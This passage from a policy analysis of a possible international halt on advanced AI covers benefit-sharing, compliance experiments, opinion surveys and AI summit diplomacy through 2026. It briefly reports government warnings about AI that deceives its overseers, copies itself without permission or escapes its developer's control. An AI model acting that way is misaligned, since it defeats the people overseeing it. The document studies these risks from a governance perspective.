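| Yearly payments | Later payments | Money already received and what it bought |

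Yearly payments and online access to a model fit a halt best, because the provider can stop them without recovering anything from a country that breaks the rules. A halt would still permit existing models that its members judged safe, so members could share these without training new ones. Rented computing power is also easy to withdraw, but the provider would have to check that customers weren't using it for forbidden training.

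Sharing technology could do more harm to a race strategy. Dennis and colleagues cite a model in which sharing narrows the leader's advantage enough for a weaker country to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Conditional access also requires suppliers to enforce their own conditions. In 2008, the United States persuaded the nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their rule against selling to countries without full inspections. India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors but kept its weapons and didn't join the NPT. The United States cared more about a closer partnership with India than about reserving nuclear trade for countries that had given up nuclear weapons. An AI supplier could have similar reasons to overlook violations by a useful ally or a large customer.

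### Dependence on the provider

A provider takes less risk when it can withdraw the benefits it shares, but the recipient can rely on them less. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that sharing may keep recipients dependent, and that past efforts in health and space rarely reduced inequalities of power. They expect AI benefit-sharing to strengthen the United States and China unless other countries gain more control over its terms.

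Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that relied on promised benefits could end up worse off than before if the provider withdrew them. A hospital system built around a foreign model, for instance, might stop working if access ended. Providers could also forbid recipients to develop competing models or require them to use a particular company's cloud services. The June order that made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models shows that a government can cut off customers who have done nothing wrong.

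This criticism is hard to answer because dependence also makes the bargain enforceable. South Korea's need for American support helped stop it from buying the plutonium plant. If a country could easily replace everything it received under an AI agreement, threatening to withdraw those benefits would do little to deter it from cheating.

An agreement could let a supplier cut off access only after an independent body had confirmed a breach of the safety rules, so that a trade dispute wouldn't be enough. Rich countries could also pay several years of benefits into a fund at the start, which would protect recipients if one donor changed its mind. A voting rule like the Multilateral Fund's would stop either donors or recipients from controlling the money alone. Joint control could slow the response to a real breach, so the agreement might let its technical body suspend access briefly while the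 members decided.

These protections would be weaker if one country gained such a large lead in AI that it could ignore any penalty for breaking its promises. Poorer countries therefore have more reason to secure money and voting rights early, while the leading countries still need their cooperation. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could use its large market to demand better terms, including help building advanced AI at home. That would make India less dependent, but it would also enable one more country to build the systems a halt is meant to prevent.

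## Experiments and surveys on having a say

Chips and money give a country a material reason to keep an agreement. Having a say in the rules might give it another reason, because people may follow a rule more willingly when they helped make it. Researchers have tested this idea on students in laboratories and on citizens who deal with the police. Governments are harder to study because researchers can't randomly assign them to treaties.

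### Choosing a fine or having it imposed

Groups that vote for a strict rule may obey it simply because they contain more cooperative people. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) separates this selection effect from the effect of voting.

In one experiment, 276 undergraduates at Brown University played a game in changing pairs within groups of four. Each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 50 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. A player always earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected.

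After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 points to 48. The computer then randomly determined whether the votes counted and, if they didn't, whether the fine applied. The students knew whether their votes had counted. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had imposed it.

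In the first round after the vote, 82% of the fine's supporters cooperated if their group had chosen it, but only 58% did if the computer had imposed it. Among the fine's opponents, the figures were 41% and 42%, so the vote at first increased cooperation only among supporters. Opponents in groups that chose the fine cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters, but this effect faded before the end.

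The fine mattered more than the vote. In that first round, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to the fine, 14 to the fact that the group chose it, and 4 to selection.

Even with the fine, players could expect to earn more by cooperating only if they were at least 94% sure that their partner would cooperate too. A halt that fails if one capable actor stays outside creates a similar problem. A successful vote might help by showing players that others want to cooperate. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with 148 more students and telling some groups that at least two of their four members had supported the fine. When the computer imposed the fine on those groups, 62.5% of its supporters cooperated, still well below 82%. Knowing how others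 had voted therefore explained only about a fifth of the effect. The researchers suggest that a group's own decision may also strengthen a norm of cooperation.

### Penalties too weak to deter

*Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) tested whether a vote can make people obey a rule they would gain by breaking. The experiment put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into groups of three and gave each student 20 points to keep or put into a common fund. Every point in the fund paid half a point to each member, so contributing helped the group, but a student who kept all 20 points ended up 10 points better off than one who gave them all. The rule required students to give everything. The penalty for giving less was either 4 points, too little to deter a selfish student, or 14 points, which was enough.

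When the experimenters imposed the weak penalty, students contributed 38% of their points, not significantly more than the 30% they gave with no penalty. In groups that voted for the weak penalty, they contributed 64%. Voting made little difference to contributions under the severe penalty. Students gave 93% when the experimenters imposed it and 96% when their group chose it.

Under the weak penalty, people who had voted against the rule contributed as much as its supporters once it passed, unlike opponents in the first round at Brown, who ignored the outcome of the vote. The two experiments also point to different causes. Students in St. Gallen expected the other two members to contribute about 25% if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95% if both had. Tyran and Feld conclude that a yes vote signals willingness to cooperate, and that people tend to obey a weakly enforced rule when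 they expect others to. The published version, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), gives the same explanation.

In both experiments, the computer or the experimenters caught every breach. If inspectors caught only half, a cheat facing the severe 14-point penalty would lose 7 points on average, less than the 10 points gained by cheating. To deter a selfish person with that penalty, inspectors would have to catch more than 71% of breaches. In a halt, they might reach that level for large data centres but probably not for secret research on algorithms, where even a severe penalty would act like a weak one. A say in the rules may therefore matter most for the parts of a halt that are hardest to inspect.

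### When people vote no

Comparisons of chosen rules with imposed ones leave out the groups that reject the rule. At Brown, 129 of the 276 students voted against a fine that could have made everyone better off. Groups that reject a rule cooperate very little, so one drawback of letting people vote on a rule is that they may reject it.

The table combines the published results to show what happens on average when groups decide for themselves. For Brown, the figures cover all ten rounds after the vote. The last column shows how likely a yes vote would have to be for asking people to produce the same average cooperation as imposing the rule.

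| Rule | Imposed | Voted in | Voted down | Average when groups decide | Chance of a yes vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at Brown | 33% | 65% | 12% | 37% | 40% |
| Weak penalty in St. Gallen | 38% | 64% | 22% | 47% | 38% |
| Severe penalty in St. Gallen | 93% | 96% | 15% | 76% | 96% |

Letting groups decide worked better than imposing the penalty when it was weak, and worse when it was severe. At Brown, the difference was small and depended on the period, and in the first round alone the imposed fine did better, by 50% to 43%. A vote on a strong penalty makes sense only when people are almost certain to approve it, but a vote on a weak one can be worth holding even if it will probably fail.

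The experimenters could easily impose a rule whenever they liked. Nobody can impose a halt on both the United States and China, so those two governments have to agree to one, regardless of the results in the table. The comparison is more useful for thinking about smaller countries that the two might pressure into joining. If the two governments can monitor and punish such a country effectively, its consent adds little to compliance, although it may still be entitled to a say.

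The benefit of voting also seems to depend on the task. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the result from Brown with a different statistical method, but finds no benefit from voting in another experiment, where students' pay didn't depend on how hard others worked. This is encouraging for a halt, because each member's restraint is useful only if the others hold back too.

### Fair treatment and obedience to the law

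Most people never vote on the laws they live under, but they can judge whether officials listen to them and treat them fairly. Researchers call this kind of treatment procedural justice. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that when officials treat people fairly, those people come to see the law as legitimate and are then more likely to obey it.

A meta-analysis of 64 studies from 1990 to early 2018 found that fair treatment was much more strongly related to belief in legitimacy than that belief was to obeying the law. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between fair treatment and belief in legitimacy was 0.47. The correlation between belief in legitimacy and obeying the law was 0.14, so differences in belief account for about 2% of the differences in compliance. In studies that followed the same people over time, the second correlation was 0.23, which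 corresponds to about 5% of the differences.

Even these weak relationships may not be causal. People who often break the law are likely to clash with the police and may think the police unfair as a result, so disobedience could cause the belief instead of the other way round. In a 2017 exchange with Tyler in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (volume 13), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that it was too early to base police reforms on the theory without better causal studies. When they reviewed newer research in 2020, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, they still saw no evidence that policies to make treatment fairer lead people to obey the law more. *The limits of procedural justice* likewise finds little evidence that such policies substantially improve cooperation with the police, or that fair procedures matter more than fair outcomes.

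Trials of police programmes are somewhat more encouraging. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* reviews programmes that encouraged officers to do things such as let people speak and treat them with respect. The programmes had positive effects on every outcome, and all but the effect on legitimacy were statistically significant. The programmes may therefore have worked, but perhaps not by making people see the police as more legitimate.

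This research fits the weakest version of the claim about legitimacy, that it helps. However, most laws that police enforce already have penalties and broad moral support, so legitimacy may add little. It may matter more for an engineer who knows of a secret training run, because the authorities may never find out unless she tells them.

### From students to governments

Dal Bó and colleagues say it isn't clear how far their results apply to democracy at the level of a state. Their small groups may be less of a problem for a halt, since only a few governments lead in AI. A bigger difference is that each student who voted also decided whether to cooperate, while the people who vote on a treaty rarely run their country's data centres or order its secret programmes. Officials and engineers would have to feel bound by the vote too, even though they may have opposed the treaty or taken their jobs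 long after it was approved.

Ian Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), argues that governments can follow rules because they believe they should. He gives three reasons why anyone obeys a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest and legitimacy. Punishment requires constant monitoring, and self-interest works only while obeying is beneficial. A government that accepts a rule as legitimate stops weighing whether to obey it each time, because the rule has become part of how it understands its own interests.

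Hurd's main example is sovereignty. Most governments treat a weaker neighbour's border as settled, even where nobody could force them to respect it, and don't reconsider every year whether they would gain by seizing territory. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that a long-established norm can still fail to restrain a powerful state.

It is hard to observe why governments obey a rule. They may respect a border out of fear or convenience as much as a belief that it is legitimate. The norm of sovereignty also developed over centuries. A halt to AI development would start without that history, so it would have to rely on punishment and self-interest at first, even if legitimacy could later make it easier to maintain.

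### Whether treaties change behaviour or select the willing

Suppose 60 of 100 governments already intend to respect a limit. If only those 60 sign a treaty, every member will comply and no outsider will, yet the treaty will have changed nothing. The Brown experiment solved this selection problem by letting a computer override the vote.

Governments that accept Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promise not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. But they may have made it because they already expected to be able to keep it. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) used a statistical model that allowed for unmeasured reasons for signing, and found that the promise itself did little to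 constrain governments.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They compared governments that had accepted the rule with similar ones that hadn't, and still found that the commitment affected behaviour. Their method can adjust only for measured differences, while von Stein's depends on assumptions about unmeasured ones. The size of the effect remains uncertain, as does the effect of ratification on how long treaties last.

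A treaty could still be useful if it mostly attracted governments that already expected to comply, because signing would show others which governments those were. That might help a group of cautious governments trust each other enough to start a halt. It would do much less to stop a capable government that wanted to continue, and giving that government a vote might not change its mind.

### Fair procedures and useful results

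Citizens' opinion of an international body can affect whether their governments support it. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg reported a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They varied what people read about how international organisations made decisions and what those organisations achieved. Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were, in each of the three areas studied: the economy, security and climate change.

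The result suggests that an effective AI agency could still lose legitimacy if people thought it made decisions unfairly, and that inclusiveness might not protect an agency that failed to prevent accidents. But changing someone's opinion of an organisation in a survey is easier than getting them to accept one of its decisions when it leaves them worse off.

Peter Esaiasson and colleagues studied acceptance more directly in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). In a large number of experiments, fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the outcome mattered far more. A government that loses a vote on the training ceiling may therefore resent the decision even if it thinks the vote was fair. This is another reason to offer benefits to those who lose, as well as a say.

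In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other experts on AI governance in two rounds in 2024. The panel rated the United Nations, the international forum with the widest membership, considerably lower than other forums for global cooperation on AI, such as technical standards bodies and agreements among smaller groups of countries. The researchers interpret this as doubt about whether the UN system is effective and fast enough for AI.

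In the first round, 86% of the experts thought it desirable for strong global treaties or governing bodies to exist by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. They also wanted citizens to take part in AI governance, but ranked this last when they had to choose among priorities. One expert said democratic decisions are slow because governments have to consult every group in society, and suggested faster methods that keep safeguards in place.

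These opinions are weak evidence about what the UN could do. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, and only 19 experts answered the second round, which included the question on forums. Their doubts are also more about the UN than about wide participation in general. Some experts thought that involving citizens worldwide might require a new intergovernmental organisation for AI.

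### What people say about superintelligence

A government needn't spend months persuading voters who already agree with its plans, though experts may regard public participation as slow. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation.

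The 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. Both groups might vote to begin a halt, but they would disagree about when to end it. The question also doesn't specify who would judge the proof of safety or how strong that proof would have to be.

British opinion looked similar. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, another group that campaigns for restrictions. Time magazine reported that 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. The larger majority for safety tests suggests that many people want strict conditions on new AI without wanting a ban.

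In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. The survey, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules. Respondents preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Yet roughly four in five also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

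Those two answers conflict only if safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, and Gallup's trade-off didn't mention that possibility. It also combined AI safety with data security, which many people value for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The 80% therefore doesn't show that people support a halt. All three surveys predate Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, so opinion may have changed.

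### How support could shrink

None of these questions described a halt treaty like MIRI's draft, which provides for chip monitoring and military strikes. People who want to stop superintelligence may not accept those measures. Many would also lose something they hope for, such as faster medical research.

If the Future of Life Institute's 64% is accurate, support would fall below half if more than 22% of supporters changed their minds and nobody moved the other way. Campaigns can cause shifts of about that size. In Switzerland, an early poll put support for a new climate law at about 60%. Opponents campaigned on the cost of fuel and other expenses, and almost 52% of voters rejected the law in June 2021.

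For *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of possible climate agreements with different terms. Support fell as costs rose, but it was higher when more countries took part, when the agreement shared costs in ways people considered fair, and when it included a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. Wide participation may also increase public support for a halt, because voters don't want to make sacrifices while other countries continue. But this benefit comes from other countries accepting the limits, which they could do without having a vote on the terms.

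### Which plans a public vote would help

More survey respondents favour a halt than an unrestricted race. A government proposing a conditional halt would start with majority support in the United States and perhaps in Britain, but could lose it once opponents described the drawbacks. It would be more likely to keep it if the treaty let people continue using existing AI, as MIRI's draft does, and stated the conditions for resuming development.

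Voters could approve a race strategy that promised both safety and a lead, as Amodei's June plan does. They would have to choose between the two only if safety tests began to reduce the coalition's lead. A government that asked for consent at the start might therefore get it without learning whether people would accept more danger to win the race. MacAskill's joint project would have more trouble winning approval, because it would bring AGI sooner, and most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was proven safe.

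Surveys offer little help to anyone planning a pivotal act. Even if most people wanted someone to stop all dangerous AI projects, they might not accept a particular group doing it by force.

American and British majorities also can't speak for people elsewhere. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The question concerned ordinary AI products, not superintelligence, and online surveys in China tend to reach richer and more urban people. Still, the difference suggests that consulting more of the world's population might weaken support for a halt. Countries that expect AI to make them richer could demand a higher training ceiling or more compensation.

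Holding a public vote before lifting a halt, instead of before starting it, could reduce both the delay and the risk of rejection. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Under such a rule, governments could start a halt through their normal procedures and hold a public vote before lifting it. AI development would not continue during the campaign, and if voters said no, the halt would stay in place. But people living under the halt would have had no direct say in whether it began. A government that wanted to resume development could also leave the treaty without a vote, unless its own laws required one.

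## Open and closed AI diplomacy since 2023

Governments have held AI talks both with many countries and in small groups. Four international summits since 2023 ended in joint declarations, and in July 2026 the United Nations (UN) opened a dialogue to every country. Meanwhile, the United States formed Pax Silica, a coalition on chip supplies, agreed to talks with China, and signed an accord with six technology companies. China has presented its own cooperation body to countries that the United States leaves out.

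No government has used these forums to negotiate a halt, so they are weak evidence about how such talks would go. But they show what governments were willing to put in writing about catastrophic risk, and whether smaller groups agreed on anything stronger. For Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the third column of the table gives the time since the previous summit, and drafting probably took less time than that.

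| Forum | Participants | Time to a text | Catastrophic risk | Binding force | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 5 months after Britain announced the summit | Warns of catastrophic harm and loss of control | None | More summits; safety institutes in several countries |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 6½ months | Describes help with weapons and AI that evades control | None | 16 companies made safety pledges; the Paris text omits the promised risk thresholds |
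| Paris summit, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Under 9 months | Absent | None | A platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 12 months | Absent | None | Two more endorsements |
| UN Dialogue, July 2026 | 163 countries | 6 months of consultations | Safety is one theme among many | None | A second Dialogue is in preparation |
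| Pax Silica, since December 2025 | The US and selected partners | Unclear | Outside its main purpose | Membership depends on political alignment | India joined in February 2026 |
| Shanghai body, July 2026 | China and countries that join | About a year after China proposed it | Development comes first | Unclear | Too recent to judge |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | 2 countries | Separate statements within a day | A channel for AI incidents | No limits announced | Next exchange due by November |
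| White House Accord, September 2026 | The US president and 6 companies | About two weeks after Trump dismissed guardrails | Internal controls and audits | None | Trump promised to name an overseer |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people cause it deliberately or lose control of the systems. The promises were much weaker than the warning, since governments agreed only to study the risks together and develop policies at home, and each country remained free to choose its own approach.

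A smaller group met on the second day. *Safety Testing* (2023), a UK government statement, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. The summits therefore combined a wide meeting with a narrow one from the beginning.

At Seoul, leaders and ministers issued separate texts, which the Australian government published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU referred only to a broad range of risks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU were much more specific, describing AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, deceive its overseers or copy itself without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

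The larger group at Seoul therefore agreed to the stronger warning. The leaders may only have left the details to their ministers, but this shows that a wide membership doesn't always produce a vaguer text. However, MLex (2024), a news service on regulation, reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

China returned to sign the Paris statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories. The statement praises the earlier summits' work on safety but does not mention catastrophic harm or the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on. The only risks the signatories promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity". Most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, energy and development.

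The New Delhi declaration goes further in the same direction. In *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists 89 endorsers, including the United States, China and Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The declaration's security section supports voluntary, industry-led measures, and the other six themes are mostly about spreading AI and its benefits.

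The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration, counting compounds such as "risk-based". The New Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times. Word counts are a crude measure, and the two later texts are shorter, but the earlier warnings are also missing from them.

### Whether inclusion weakened the texts

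The number of signatories tripled between the Seoul and New Delhi summits as the warnings disappeared. The models of breadth and depth would predict this if the new members cared less about catastrophe. Evidence from the UN's consultations also supports this explanation. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

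However, France, as host, may have changed the summit's agenda before the new members had any influence. The first meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but France had named its own the AI Action Summit by May 2024, when leaders in Seoul used that name in their declaration. Velasco and colleagues, writing shortly before the Paris summit, observed that each summit had largely followed the host's national priorities, and that France had added subjects such as the future of work and culture.

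Hosts also choose whom to invite. A government that wants a summit about development has good reason to invite more developing countries, so its priorities could cause both the wider participation and the weaker language on risk. In that case, inviting fewer countries wouldn't have kept the warnings in the text.

The change of government in the United States is another possible cause. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and The Tribune reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The final text therefore didn't need the American government's approval, though its drafters may have softened it to try to win that approval. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security, so weak terms can put off some countries even if they attract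 others.

The American government probably had more influence on the New Delhi text, because it signed it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States might have refused to sign again if the declaration had called for joint action against catastrophic risk.

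But the warnings were already missing from a draft dated 10 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so last-minute bargaining in New Delhi did not remove them. The draft still had blanks for the names of the endorsing countries, and the final text differs from it by little more than corrections. The draft was itself a revision, so governments may have removed stronger language earlier. Or India may have left it out from the start because it expected objections.

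Commercial interests could have had a similar effect. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit continued a shift from governance to commerce that had begun in Paris, and that it often felt like a trade fair. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. A host trying to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid language that might lead to limits on their products.

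The companies' pledges also changed. At Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe would set thresholds for unmanageable risks, with advice from governments and safety institutes. At New Delhi, leading companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their systems in more languages. The host's agenda and the companies' commercial interests are the more likely reasons companies promised less about severe risk. More countries signed the governments' declaration, but that can't directly explain the change in the companies' pledges.

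Many people in New Delhi still wanted to discuss catastrophe. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors talked about loss of control and other dangers with more urgency than ever, but the official outcome left those dangers out. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, called at a side session for a slowdown until scientists broadly agreed that continuing was safe. He thought the United States was reluctant because it relied on AI for its power, while most other countries didn't understand how large the danger was.

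Four summits are too few to separate these causes. Still, the order of events suggests that the hosts' priorities and the new American government mattered more than the number of signatories. France changed the agenda first, and nearly thirty countries had already acknowledged a catastrophic danger together at Bletchley. The larger membership probably made it harder to bring the subject back, because many new participants wanted to talk about development.

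The declarations are also an easy test of inclusiveness, since a warning doesn't commit anyone to stop anything. EU governments approved the Paris statement in about a day, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and finished four days before the summit opened. A training ceiling would restrict some of them much more, so they would probably take much longer to approve it.

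### Every country in the room

The UN Dialogue was open to every government on equal terms. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants at the meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments committed to the Dialogue in September 2024, and arranging it took almost two years, including six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

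The United Nations (2026) described the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and it was never meant to produce binding rules. The main result was a summary by its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The first two areas of agreement listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* are that AI could help countries develop if they manage its risks, and that large gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.

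*New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without their consent. Those societies can't refuse the experiment through a meeting that has no power to limit it.

The consultations suggest that who takes part matters as well as how many. If most groups outside government put safety first, giving them more influence might strengthen an agreement on catastrophic risk, while adding more governments might shift the talks towards development. But the submissions came from people who chose to write, and may not represent the public. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still make the decisions in international AI talks even when companies and civil groups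 take part. He also notes that only a few states participate continuously in the most important talks. Giving every participant a seat therefore doesn't guarantee them equal influence.

By 12 November, new co-chairs were preparing a plan for the Dialogue's second meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The paper recommends using the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI to organise that meeting. Continuing to meet is a modest result, but regular talks could be useful if governments later decided to negotiate limits.

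### Chips from Washington, cooperation from Beijing

Pax Silica is a much more selective group. The United States started it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals that go into them, and to counter Chinese efforts in AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. India joined while hosting its own summit, which was a broader forum.

Pax Silica resembles Amodei's proposal for democracies to share chips. Ryan objected to that proposal because outsiders would have no part in making the rules. Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital governance at the Geneva Graduate Institute, says membership in Pax Silica depends on political alignment with Washington. The coalition could have more practical force than any summit declaration, because its members control supplies that other countries need. Under a halt, the same control could limit dangerous training runs,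 but the coalition exists to secure production for its members.

China is making a different offer. In July 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a year later Xi Jinping presented a new China-led body at a conference in Shanghai, which Schoemaker describes as a direct appeal to the global South. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (EIN Presswire, 2026) calls for poorer countries to benefit equally from AI and supports open-source development. Open models would spread capability as well as benefits, so this offer could make a later halt harder to enforce.

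The two offers show that exclusion can hurt even a coalition that controls the best chips, because a government that Washington turns away can look to Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for a programme of China's World Internet Conference, argues that export controls make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on AI safety. Beijing has an obvious interest in that argument, since the controls mainly target China. Other countries' willingness to join the Shanghai body is also only weak evidence that they would have accepted limits on AI if Washington had included them.

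### Two governments and six companies

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the following day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

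The different names may reflect different ideas of what the talks are for. Even so, a channel for incidents could have a practical use that the summit declarations lack. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, one government could warn the other so that the other would not mistake the system's actions for an attack. Exchanging information is also the first step in Scher and colleagues' hypothetical path to a halt. But neither government has announced limits on its own AI development as part of the dialogue.

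The White House Accord of 29 September involved even fewer governments. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These steps could help a company find a dangerous weakness in its safeguards.

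The accord came quickly, about two weeks after Trump said, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored the auditor would face no legal penalty, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

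The White House Accord is narrow and was agreed quickly, but it is unenforceable. The companies' pledges at Seoul were also voluntary, but they covered developers in China, Europe and the Middle East. The Accord's narrower scope made it faster to reach but no more binding. Congress could still make its terms enforceable against the American companies by turning them into law.

Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). An official with a staff could press companies to keep their promises, but he would need legal powers to compel them.

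### A core group for advanced AI

Velasco and colleagues would combine the wide and narrow approaches by splitting future summits into two tracks, the first on the dangers of advanced AI and the second on its public benefits. For the first track, they suggest a possible list of 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. They would also include the leading AI companies, perhaps only as observers.

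They argue that a small group can reach concrete results more easily, and that no other forum is devoted to the most capable systems. Countries with fewer resources already take part in UN bodies that deal with AI more broadly. Any political declaration would focus on the first track, so that debates over jobs or culture couldn't crowd out catastrophic risk. The core group would also meet between the yearly summits to keep up with the technology.

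The plan would partly solve the problem of changing hosts. Three successive hosts would coordinate their work, and a committee from the first track would keep an agenda for several years. This might have kept the Seoul thresholds under discussion in Paris. But each host would still have final say over what its summit produced, so a government that disliked the subject could leave it out again.

Shrinking the group would do less to resolve disagreements among the members who remain. The United States and China would be in the first track, and either could oppose strict terms there as easily as in a meeting of ninety countries. Excluding Kenya or Chile wouldn't change the US government's view of central oversight. The smaller group would help most if its leading members already wanted limits and needed somewhere to work out the details.

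Velasco and colleagues expect the complaint that "a small club of rich countries" is deciding for everyone else. Their proposed list gives some grounds for it, because all 15 countries on it attended Bletchley, but it omits the five African and Latin American countries that signed the declaration there. Only core group members could bid to host a summit, which would also rule out Switzerland, where the organisers of the New Delhi side session expected the next summit.

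Governments outside the group would have little say in how the dangers are handled, even though an accident or attack could harm their people too. The UN argues for the Geneva Dialogue on the same grounds, that the countries most exposed to AI's effects have had the least say in its rules. Schoemaker objects that countries without leading AI companies have to choose between patrons whose terms they didn't write. He wants them to pool their resources and bargain together.

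African countries have begun to try this. The Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council in November 2025, after a $60 billion fund was announced earlier that year. Schoemaker says most of the money has not yet arrived. If the alliance could buy computing power for many countries at once, it would have something to offer the core group in return for a say in the first track.

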